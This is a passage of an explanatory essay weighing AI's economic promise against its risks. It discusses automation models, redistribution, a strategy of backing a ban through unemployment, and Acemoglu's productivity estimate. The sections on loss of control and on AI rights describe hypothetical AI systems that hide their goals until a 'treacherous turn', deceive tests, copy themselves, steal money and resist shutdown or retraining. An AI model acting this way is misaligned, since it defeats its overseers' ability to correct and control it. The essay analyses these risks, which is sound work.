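They also tested what happens when software becomes free for every firm to use. In the long run, skilled workers were 9.7% worse off and unskilled workers 8% better off. When coders could instead license the same code to every firm at once, all households gained 11.5%. In this model, a public claim on the profits from technology would help workers more reliably than free access to the technology.

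The bleak result depends on how much people save. It assumes that the young save 20% of their income. When Benzell and colleagues raised the saving rate to 85%, national income ended 16.8% higher, wages fell by only 2.2%, and later generations were better off. The labour share still fell, as it did in all their simulations. They acknowledge that the model also implies rising interest rates, whereas real rates had fallen steadily since the mid-1980s.

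In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff defends the assumption that each generation spends what it has, arguing that there is hardly any evidence that people widely save for later generations. He thinks the root problem with AI is redundancy, not rogue robots. He also rejects a more hopeful model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people always find new work because only people can invent new tasks, since he says AI is already helping to invent products. But he admits that one journal after another rejected *Robots Are Us* as too conjectural.

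*Robots Are Us* and *Capital in the 22nd Century* describe dangers that are unlikely to occur together. If owners spend their wealth, as in *Robots Are Us*, capital shrinks and output can fall. If they save and reinvest it, as Trammell and Patel expect, output grows while ownership becomes more concentrated. Rich families and companies do reinvest much of their income, so growing but concentrated income seems the more likely problem. There would then be plenty to redistribute, but it would be hard to get owners to give it up.

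### Workers with nothing to withhold

Redistribution requires a government willing to take from owners and give to people whose labour nobody needs. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that governments would stay willing, and they compare AI to oil. A ruler who lives on oil revenue can neglect schools, hospitals and public opinion, because the revenue does not depend on a skilled or contented population. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did most of the work, companies and governments everywhere would have less reason to invest in people.

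Workers won higher pay, and in many countries the vote, partly because they could stop work. When machines do the same jobs, employers can ignore a strike, and class conflict may end because workers have lost the means to fight. Strikes would also become rarer under Albus's scheme, so a fall in strikes alone would not show that workers had gained anything. Class conflict is also about power. A government could pay its citizens generously while they lost any say in what the owners of AI did, and some writers regard this gradual disempowerment as another way of losing control of AI.

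Voting is the most promising reply, since a vote counts whether or not the voter has a job. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* contends that electoral competition gives politicians in democracies strong reasons to share the gains widely. It adds that automation would weaken the usual objection to high taxes and benefits, which is that they discourage work. Pensioners are encouraging evidence, because they no longer work and cannot strike, but they vote and governments spend heavily on them. However, today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them, and the owners of AI would have no such expectation.

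Elections also protect people only if the losers obey the result. At present, the tax officials, judges, police and soldiers who enforce a tax on owners are people who can refuse orders. If AI took over much of their work, whoever controlled it would find it easier to ignore both the voters and the tax. A public fund is therefore more likely to last if citizens set it up while employers still need them than if they ask for it afterwards. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and the public fund it built has kept the wealth in common ownership.

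Even a successful settlement of this kind might not extend to poor countries. The Argument points out that poor countries have usually begun to grow rich by making clothes with cheap labour, and that robots would take away this route. Their citizens can't vote in the countries where the AI companies pay tax, and rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to poor ones. Some poor countries would still have minerals to sell, but if machines did the mining, whoever controlled the government would get the income. That would make a coup more tempting, and The Argument warns of endless rounds of violence. AI could then ease class conflict in rich countries while making it deadlier in poor ones, although cheap AI tools might also help poor countries build industries.

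### Displaced workers as a brake on AI

Workers could also use their strength to stop AI while employers still need them. In *Automation and its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) hope that they will. They start from the view that humanity's survival may require a long-lasting ban on research into the most advanced AI. Three other philosophers, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, had suggested using AI accidents to win support for such a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that letting accidents happen is hard to justify, that companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, and that a large one may come too late. A dangerous system might also give no warning.

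Sterri and Skjelbred expect that if AI quickly caused mass unemployment, unions would demand a ban, and small businesses and employers' organisations might join them if they faced losses too. Labour movements can organise across borders better than the small groups now concerned with AI safety. Their members would support a freeze on frontier AI to keep their jobs, even if they did not believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the freeze would also protect everyone else.

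The plan works only if the shock is sudden. If automation comes gradually, some workers find new jobs, governments calm the others with small concessions, and people who lose out blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, supporters of a ban might favour faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use and a universal basic income.

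That puts them in direct conflict with Altman and Albus. A public fund that paid everyone a dividend from AI would remove much of the anger that a ban depends on, and it would give every citizen a financial reason to vote against one. If sharing the gains did reduce class conflict, it would also weaken opposition that might have restrained AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred concede that their strategy is "ethically dubious". They argue that it is still better than exploiting accidents, because society already allows firms to replace workers with machines, and automation has benefited almost everyone in the long run. This defence is weak, because the people who carry out the plan would be trying to prevent those long-run benefits. They also admit that sudden unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The plan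 also needs one group to speed up automation while another gains the trust of the workers harmed by it, and Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that the plan might fail if this became publicly known.

AI might also become dangerous before it displaces many workers, because a company can build a powerful system faster than the economy can adopt it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI companies need revenue to attract further investment, so they have to sell systems that replace workers while they develop more powerful ones. But investors can finance years of research in the expectation of profits, and Sterri and Skjelbred themselves observe that businesses have been slow to adopt AI.

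Workers might also settle for less than a ban on research. A union could protect its members by winning job guarantees or a rule against using AI in its own industry, while laboratories continued their research. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that a ban on using AI would probably not stop research. If the ban later collapsed, companies could release much more capable systems all at once, with less real-world testing and a larger shock to employment than gradual automation would have caused.

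## The case against: loss of control and rebellion

Sterri and Skjelbred would accept sudden mass unemployment because they think humanity's survival may depend on a ban. The best-known argument for that view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. *Book Review*, a sympathetic account, explains that the prediction covers only superintelligence built in roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, which the title omits. The reviewer would also add "probably" before "dies". Barnett and colleagues reject the book's conclusion but still treat the book as the closest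 thing to a standard statement of the case.

A more technical version comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the scientists whose research made present AI possible. The argument has four steps:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals that its developers intend.
2. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more by staying in operation and gaining resources.
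3. A capable system can conceal what it is pursuing until people can no longer stop it.
4. People cannot undo the result.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, would give the conclusion about a 41% chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step of such an argument does not automatically support the others, so it matters which step a critic attacks.

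### Goals that nobody chose

Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, by rewarding the behaviour they want and adjusting the system until it earns more reward. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. One is goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to express what people wanted. King Midas made this mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and his daughter did too. An AI system rewarded for reducing deadly disease could in principle score best by ending all life. Corporations exploit a similar gap between the wording of a law and its intent when their lawyers find legal ways to avoid tax.

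In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program only when it collected a coin, which usually stood at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Pursuing the coin and heading for the end had looked the same during training, so nobody could have told by watching which goal the program had learned.

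Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about human evolution in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the book's online supplement. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want hot meals, sharper axes and attractive mates. Pursuing these things served reproduction for a long time, until people became clever enough to invent birth control. By analogy, an AI system could behave well while its abilities were modest but depart from its developers' wishes once those abilities grew.

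Evolution is a loose comparison for AI training because nobody supervised it. AI developers are in some ways more like dog breeders, who can watch each litter, keep the friendly animals and end up with a friendly breed. But a strong AI system might work out what behavior its developers are looking for and fake it, which a dog can't do, so the comparison with breeding is more reassuring about weak systems than about strong ones.

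Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* denies that trained models have goals. It says they only predict the next element in a sequence, while engineers use conventional methods they understand to build the parts that set goals and make plans. That description leaves out reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which, as Bengio and colleagues note, developers use for most leading systems.

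Yudkowsky and Soares add that hard problems require persistence. They think an AI might find a simple drug for Alzheimer's disease without much persistence, but a cure for ageing would take a system that plans, runs its own experiments and keeps going when it meets obstacles. They cite OpenAI's o1, which was trained to solve general puzzles but also showed persistence in a computer security test. The cures that supporters promise may therefore depend on the persistence that opponents fear. However, the argument for loss of control depends on the system having a lasting goal, and a system can persist at an assigned task without having any goal beyond it.

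### From goals to resistance

Bengio and colleagues call self-preservation an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal. For example, a system built to prove theorems can't prove any after it is switched off, and it can prove more with more computers. Some people might also build self-preservation into a system deliberately, because they want a more lifelike companion or would be glad to see AI replace humanity. A system due to be replaced by a newer version might act against people even if it was unsure of success, because waiting would guarantee failure.

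Sienicki and Sienicki accept that such incentives can arise but deny that every capable AI must seek power. Whether more resources help a system depends on what it is trying to do and what people allow it to do. A program that translates one page and stops has no use for a second computer. The argument that AI will seek power applies mainly to systems that pursue long-term goals with few restrictions, and companies are trying to build those because they could do the most work. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion dollars. They argue that competition between companies, and between countries, favours more autonomous and therefore more dangerous systems.

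### Concealment and the point of no return

An AI system that aimed to escape human control would do better to behave as its developers wish until it was strong enough to stop them from switching it off. Bengio and colleagues, following earlier writers, call the moment when it begins to resist the "treacherous turn". Models have already deceived people in tests, but deception that a test misses would be more dangerous. Retraining a system until it no longer deceives anyone in a test may remove the deception, or it may teach the system to hide it better.

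Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that the weakest step in the case for doom is the inference from intelligence to power. It predicts that AI will solve long-standing problems, but questions whether superhuman intelligence would make a system powerful enough to kill everyone. It also suggests that people will keep control much more easily than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

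Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI system might gain power by copying itself to many computers, stealing money online, paying people to act for it and winning over a few powerful leaders. If it caused a pandemic, friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it would still take months or years. They add that nobody could list all such plans in advance. Similarly, people know the best chess programs will beat them without knowing which moves the programs will make.

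Using chess as a comparison means assuming much of what needs to be proved. Chess players start with equal forces and need only think to use them. In a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and soldiers, and even a brilliant plan would require materials and experiments. This advantage shrinks as companies put AI in charge of factories and power stations to raise productivity.

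Sienicki and Sienicki ask separately whether the harm would be permanent. People live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to stop the harm or survive it would fail. Bengio and colleagues offer part of an explanation. A system with a strong drive to preserve itself would have a reason to prevent survivors from recovering, because survivors who could rebuild could also switch it off.

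A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built. Barnett and colleagues care most about the last question, and they expect developers to learn from the faults of each generation of AI. Stix and colleagues are less hopeful. They think AI systems will probably gain enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it, and that something is highly likely to trigger it eventually.

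Collier complains in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully explain their premises. The early steps of their argument have the best support. Training does sometimes produce unintended goals, and staying in operation helps a system achieve many goals. The claim that a misaligned system would win permanently rests mainly on reasoning about systems that nobody has built. This weakness undermines the certainty of the book's title, but it does much less to undermine the position of MIRI's Aaron Scher, who told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that companies are aiming for superintelligence and "we don't know how to do that safely". Bengio and colleagues likewise appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when a harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown, people should assess the risk carefully before they take it.

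### Rebellion without resentment

The word "rebellion" recalls Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves, which is useful in some ways. AI systems are legally property, as slaves were. Slaves who planned to escape also had good reason to seem content until they left, and an AI system that planned to escape human control would have the same reason.

The comparison with slave revolts misleads about motives. Slaves rebelled because they suffered and wanted to be free. An AI system could resist being switched off without suffering, resenting anyone or even being conscious, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question. In Čapek's play, Dr. Gall believes he caused the revolt by making the Robots more like people. If the argument from misaligned goals is right, leaving the Robots as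 they were would not have made them safe.

The comparison can also suggest the wrong remedies. Good treatment might have made some slaves less inclined to revolt, but it would not change the goals of a system without feelings. Freed slaves could live alongside their former masters because they wanted much the same things from life, but a system whose only goal was to prove theorems might have no use for farmland except as a site for more computers. In one respect the comparison is too pessimistic, because slaveholders could not choose what their slaves wanted, while developers have some influence, though unreliable, over an AI system's goals.

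Most people today side with the slaves in a slave revolt, so comparing an AI rebellion to one may lead them to sympathize with machines that have no experiences. Bengio and colleagues worry that some people could give AI a drive to preserve itself because they readily see consciousness in machines and naturally feel empathy.

### Losing control without a rebellion

People could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, for example, and most consumers have money to spend because somebody needs their labour.

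When a firm replaces an employee with cheaper AI, its productivity rises, and it has one fewer person to pay, train and listen to. The state also loses a taxpayer whose education was worth funding. In the earlier example, the economy grows from 100 to 300 while the labour share falls from 60% to 15%. If the government taxes all income at 30%, its revenue triples from 30 to 90, but the part that comes from wages falls from 18 to 13.5. Workers' share of government revenue therefore drops from 60% to 15%.

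In the argument from misaligned goals, the abilities that make AI productive also make it dangerous, whereas in gradual disempowerment the productivity gains themselves cause the loss of control. Making each AI system faithful to its owner would not prevent that loss and might speed it up, because owners delegate more readily to systems they trust.

A manager who foresaw a loss of control could do little alone, because firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on states that compete for military power. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but have few such costs for AI. Once firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in learning it, so AI replaces people sooner.

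Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may keep getting richer while their influence shrinks, and the usual economic statistics would look healthy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. Food might then be hard to afford even if entertainment is almost free.

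People could also lose control of culture. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers also destroyed the people who spread it, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would disappear if AI systems wrote and spread such ideas.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. They suggest tracking the loss of control, for instance by measuring the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

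*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If a war, a financial crash or a public backlash interrupted that progress, people might have time to notice what they were losing and take some of it back.

The argument is also weaker for owners than for workers. Machines may replace everyone who works, but human owners would still have wishes and the money to act on them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, and in remarks quoted by TVW he calls the capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger. In that case some people would use AI to rule others, which is closer to class conflict than to a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners would also have to delegate, because AI would work too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to oversee.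 This is plausible for daily decisions, but owners could perhaps still sell a company or replace the systems that run it, unless they had come to depend on AI for that too.

### Paying AI to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect advanced AI to be misaligned by default and ask how people could live with it. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is one of the philosophers who suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can, so that the systems gain more from trade than from revolt. They think political rights are probably unnecessary, and that it doesn't matter whether the systems are conscious as long as they respond to incentives.

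Under present law, an AI system belongs to its developer. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals has a strong reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system has an equally strong reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals once it is shut down or retrained. Since governments would side with the company, the system has a reason to disable them as well. The company gets the benefit of replacing the system, but everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Whichever side attacks has a reason to defeat the other permanently, because a weakened enemy could recover and strike back.

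Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The table shows the payoffs, divided by 1,000.

| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3 each | People 0, AI 5 |
| People attack | People 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields a payoff of 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against an aggressive one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although each would get 3 if both stayed peaceful.

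Salib and Goldstein reject several simpler remedies. Threats of punishment do little to deter a system that already expects its owner to shut it down. People could promise not to shut it down, but it would have little reason to believe they would keep the promise as AI grew stronger. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case.

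Ordinary contracts are small enough to enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Both sides gain from such a bargain, and both would lose the gains from all future bargains if they fought. Salib and Goldstein add that a system with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

The effect of trade is easiest to see in a game that repeats with no fixed end. In this illustration, peace pays each side 3 a round. A surprise attack pays the attacker 5 once, and every later round is open conflict, which pays each side 1. If both sides value each round at half as much as the one before, peace is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. Attacking is worth 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which is also 6. Peace therefore holds if both sides value the next round at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5 times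 as much as this one. If trade raises the value of peace to 4 a round, the threshold falls to (5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = 0.25, so even quite impatient players would keep the peace.

These thresholds assume that the victim survives to fight back. If one attack wins permanently, and the winner collects 5 in every later round, peace at 3 or 4 never holds, however patient the players are. The table also includes an intermediate case, where an attack can either win permanently or fail and lead to open conflict.

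| Result of a surprise attack | When peace at 3 a round holds | When peace at 4 a round holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 once, then open conflict at 1 a round | If the next round is worth at least 0.5 of this one | If the next round is worth at least 0.25 of this one |
| Either permanent victory at 5 a round or open conflict at 1 a round | If the chance of victory is at most 50% | If the chance of victory is at most 75% |
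| Certain permanent victory at 5 a round | Never | Never |

Trade makes peace more stable while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, but no longer does so when one side can. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes this argument, which is the main objection to the proposal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different game. If fighting is worth at least as much to the AI as peace, the only equilibrium is conflict, in which people try to shut the system down first and it fights back.

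Bengio and colleagues also expect a deal to last only until AI no longer needs it. Predators need their prey to survive, but an invasive species can displace a native one that lives in the same way. AI could displace people similarly, because companies are designing it to do what people do. If both sides could foresee when AI would become strong enough to win, peace might break down much earlier, because people would have a reason to attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade would remove this temptation, but only if people believed the trade would last.

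Salib and Goldstein concede that some future systems may be so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal covers systems within a wide range around human ability. They also argue that people could remain useful trading partners long after AI surpassed them at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system earns $100 an hour designing drugs, and a person takes four hours to check records that the system could check in one. The system gains by hiring people at any wage below $25 an hour. But if it can rent another hour of computing for $8, it will offer a person no more than $2 an hour, which may be too little to live on. Comparative advantage ensures that some trade is worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that people earn enough from it to survive, or that trading with them is worth more than taking their land and power stations.

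*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a powerful AI system would also have reason to respect the law because the law would protect AI systems from one another. That could restrain even a system that had nothing to fear from people. However, AI systems might make their own agreement and leave people out. The paper also proposes giving each system inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist.

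Giving AI systems rights might make it illegal to switch a dangerous one off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that the ways legal systems balance them could be extended to AI. But balancing rights with due process takes time, and there might not be any if the system was already copying itself to other computers.

Salib and Goldstein claim that AI rights would increase wealth as well as safety. In their example, a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. If the buyer pays 3, their combined benefit rises from 2 to 6. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of such bargains to bring astronomical returns in the long run. How much AI rights would add to growth depends on what AI systems would do without them. If an owned system already works as hard and as honestly as it can, paying it mostly moves income from the owner to the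 system. Rights would create new wealth where systems would otherwise hide their abilities or resist, or where owners forbid useful trades. Companies would also have less reason to build systems whose earnings they could not keep, which opponents of fast development might count as another advantage.

A more serious difficulty is that letting AI systems own property could bring about the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If AI systems started with 1% of the world's wealth and theirs grew by 10% a year while people's grew by 5%, AI systems would own more than half after about a century. If AI systems' wealth grew by 20% a year, it would take about 35 years. People's share of economic power would shrink every year even as they got richer.

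## The case that both the boom and the revolt are overstated

Supporters who expect a boom and opponents who fear a revolt both assume that AI will soon transform society. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. If they are right, neither a vast gain nor a vast danger will arrive suddenly, so society does not have to weigh one against the other.

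Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades. They also use the phrase to advise treating AI as a tool that people can keep under control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they deny being sceptics and write that only people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" could see them that way.

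### From a better model to a richer economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, and companies turn it into products. People then learn to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage limits how fast change can happen, and a better model removes only the first limit. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Their forecast therefore does not depend on AI progress slowing. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to treat this as support for their view.

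Radiology shows how far the replacement of workers can lag behind AI's abilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of current AI methods, said about a decade ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a claim he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton spoke.

In an essay summarised by Inc. Russia, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu compares AI to electricity. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, he notes, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. The comparison may exaggerate the delay, since electricity needed new wiring in every building, while AI reaches people through computers they already own. But people can have access to AI without reorganising their work around it. In a global survey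 of workers by the consultancy PwC, 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents, according to Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu quantified the view that AI will raise productivity slowly. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in total factor productivity equals the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cut costs by 20% on a tenth of the economy's tasks, productivity would rise by 2%.

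MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs he used:

1. AI could affect tasks that make up 20% of the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, so AI changes 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks. Labour accounts for 53.5% of their value, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.
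4. The gain in productivity is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

GDP would rise somewhat more, because firms would also invest in new equipment. Infobae's *Daron Acemoglu, economista turco y premio nobel, sobre la productividad* (2026) gives Acemoglu's estimate as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated a gain of 6.8%. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, worked out the three scenarios to 2030 that Anthropic published.

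| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that share where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

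(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so 0.80 means a cut in costs of about 55%. Their definitions also differ slightly from the others, and their final figures come from a fuller model.)

Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times as large as Acemoglu's, but the inputs are multiplied together, so their result is ten times as large. Even economists at an AI company treat a gain close to Acemoglu's as possible in their modest scenario.

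In 2026 Acemoglu still defends a rounded version of his forecast. He thinks that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to do simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of American work. He expects firms to automate a quarter of those tasks, or 5% of all work, within ten years, raising GDP by about 1.5%. He presents these figures as a rough guess, according to Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon*. He admits that AI models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but says there are still few applications that firms can easily adopt.

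Faster progress in AI models most clearly raises the first input in Acemoglu's formula, the share of tasks that AI could affect. Raising that share from 20% to 50%, with the other inputs unchanged, gives a gain of only 1.7%, and raising it to 100% gives only 3.3%. A boom would also require firms to adopt AI more widely and save more when they use it. Anton Korinek accepts that adoption matters, telling Michigan Public that AI which nobody uses will have no economic impact. On savings, Acemoglu points out that engineers spend a lot of time fixing AI-written code, and that doctors often combine their own judgement with AI poorly.

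Still, the inputs tend to rise together. A system that can do more tasks will probably do many of them more cheaply, which gives more firms a reason to adopt it. The formula also measures savings on tasks people already do. The essay *contra acemoglu on ai* criticises Acemoglu's choice of which effects to count, and the most important omission is research, on which the largest growth forecasts depend. Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable guide to ten years of better office software, but it does not rule out explosive growth from automated research.

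### The work that machines cannot do

Ian Goldin, who leads a research group at Oxford, argues in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* that AI's effect on growth will be limited. He thinks it could raise output in manufacturing, law and banking, which together form roughly 20% of the American and British economies, but expects it to do little for productivity in construction, hospitality, or the care of children and old people. Even if AI doubled productivity in the first three sectors, total output would rise by only about 20%.

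Goldin offers this as a disappointing result, but it is about 30 times Acemoglu's estimate. Spread over ten years, it would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, more than doubling the recent American rate. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that the United States would be lucky to repeat even the computer boom around 2000, when output per hour grew by about 3% a year. Goldin's figure would put growth slightly above that rate over those ten years.

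The calculation also assumes that people want twice as many manufactured goods and legal and banking services. If they prefer to buy everything in the same proportions as before, some workers must move into the slower sectors, and total output rises by only 11%. Even if machines did all the work in manufacturing, law and banking, output could rise by only 25%, because 100 workers would then do the jobs that 80 did before. Economists call the remaining human work a bottleneck. The table shows how the limit changes as AI takes over more work, assuming the number of workers stays the same and machine labour costs nothing.

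| Share of work that only people can do | Highest possible output (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| None | No limit from labour |

Supporters of fast growth reply that AI will eventually do all the work, including building and care, which would remove the bottleneck. In simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, summarised in *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), full automation within 20 years raises growth about tenfold, to 18% a year. Wages fall by about 85% because labour is no longer scarce.

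The reply is mathematically correct, but the large gains depend on automating the last few tasks. Automating the first half of all work doubles output at most, while automating the next 40% can multiply it by another five. Acemoglu, who has dictated to a computer since 1997 because of trouble with his hands, has found that the last part of a task can be hard to automate. A recent version of the software was claimed to be 99% accurate, but he still has to reread every email because errors in the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence.

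People can expect AI to advance quickly and still doubt that it will cause an economic boom. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, slightly above the typical official and private forecasts of about 2%. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI would improve.

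### Lost jobs without abundance

Slow growth might not protect workers. If a machine does for $95 what a worker did for $100, the firm saves $5 and the worker loses $100 of income. Acemoglu therefore wants companies to build AI that makes workers better at their jobs, such as a program that shows a teacher which parts of a lesson the pupils did not understand.

Goldin thinks up to half of British and American jobs are vulnerable to automation, and he argues that AI might even slow growth. Data centres use so much electricity that they could push up energy prices and interest rates. Better treatment of chronic diseases would lengthen lives before medicine could do much about dementia, so more people would have to work in care. He also expects a crash in AI investment to damage retirement savings. Governments with large debts would then have little to give people who had lost their jobs. Altman's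 plan to share the gains from AI assumes the gains will be large. If Goldin is right, AI could worsen class conflict without producing the wealth that might settle it.

### Why people might stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety is largely separate. They think people can keep control of AI without much difficulty, even if misalignment remains unsolved. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to affect the world. A bank's program might detect fraud better than any accountant, but it cannot move money if the bank only lets it read the records. Engineers already limit software in this way, monitor what it does and build in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

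Slow adoption would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Hospitals, banks and power companies answer to regulators and can face ruinous claims if something goes wrong, so they have reasons to test AI in minor roles first. They can then learn from its mistakes before they depend on it.

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters to the risk of an AI takeover, because Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI system could gain power partly by winning over leaders. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, objected that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so people are unlikely to be near the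 limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and those tools now include AI. This is a good answer about forecasting but a weaker one about persuasion, because someone who uses one AI system to resist another's arguments still has to decide which of them to trust.

Yann LeCun fears centralised control of AI more than an AI takeover, because people will get their information through AI. TVW reports that some sceptics say talk of doomsday could produce regulations that favour the largest companies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society better able to absorb shocks and recover from them.

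### Dangerous before anyone buys it

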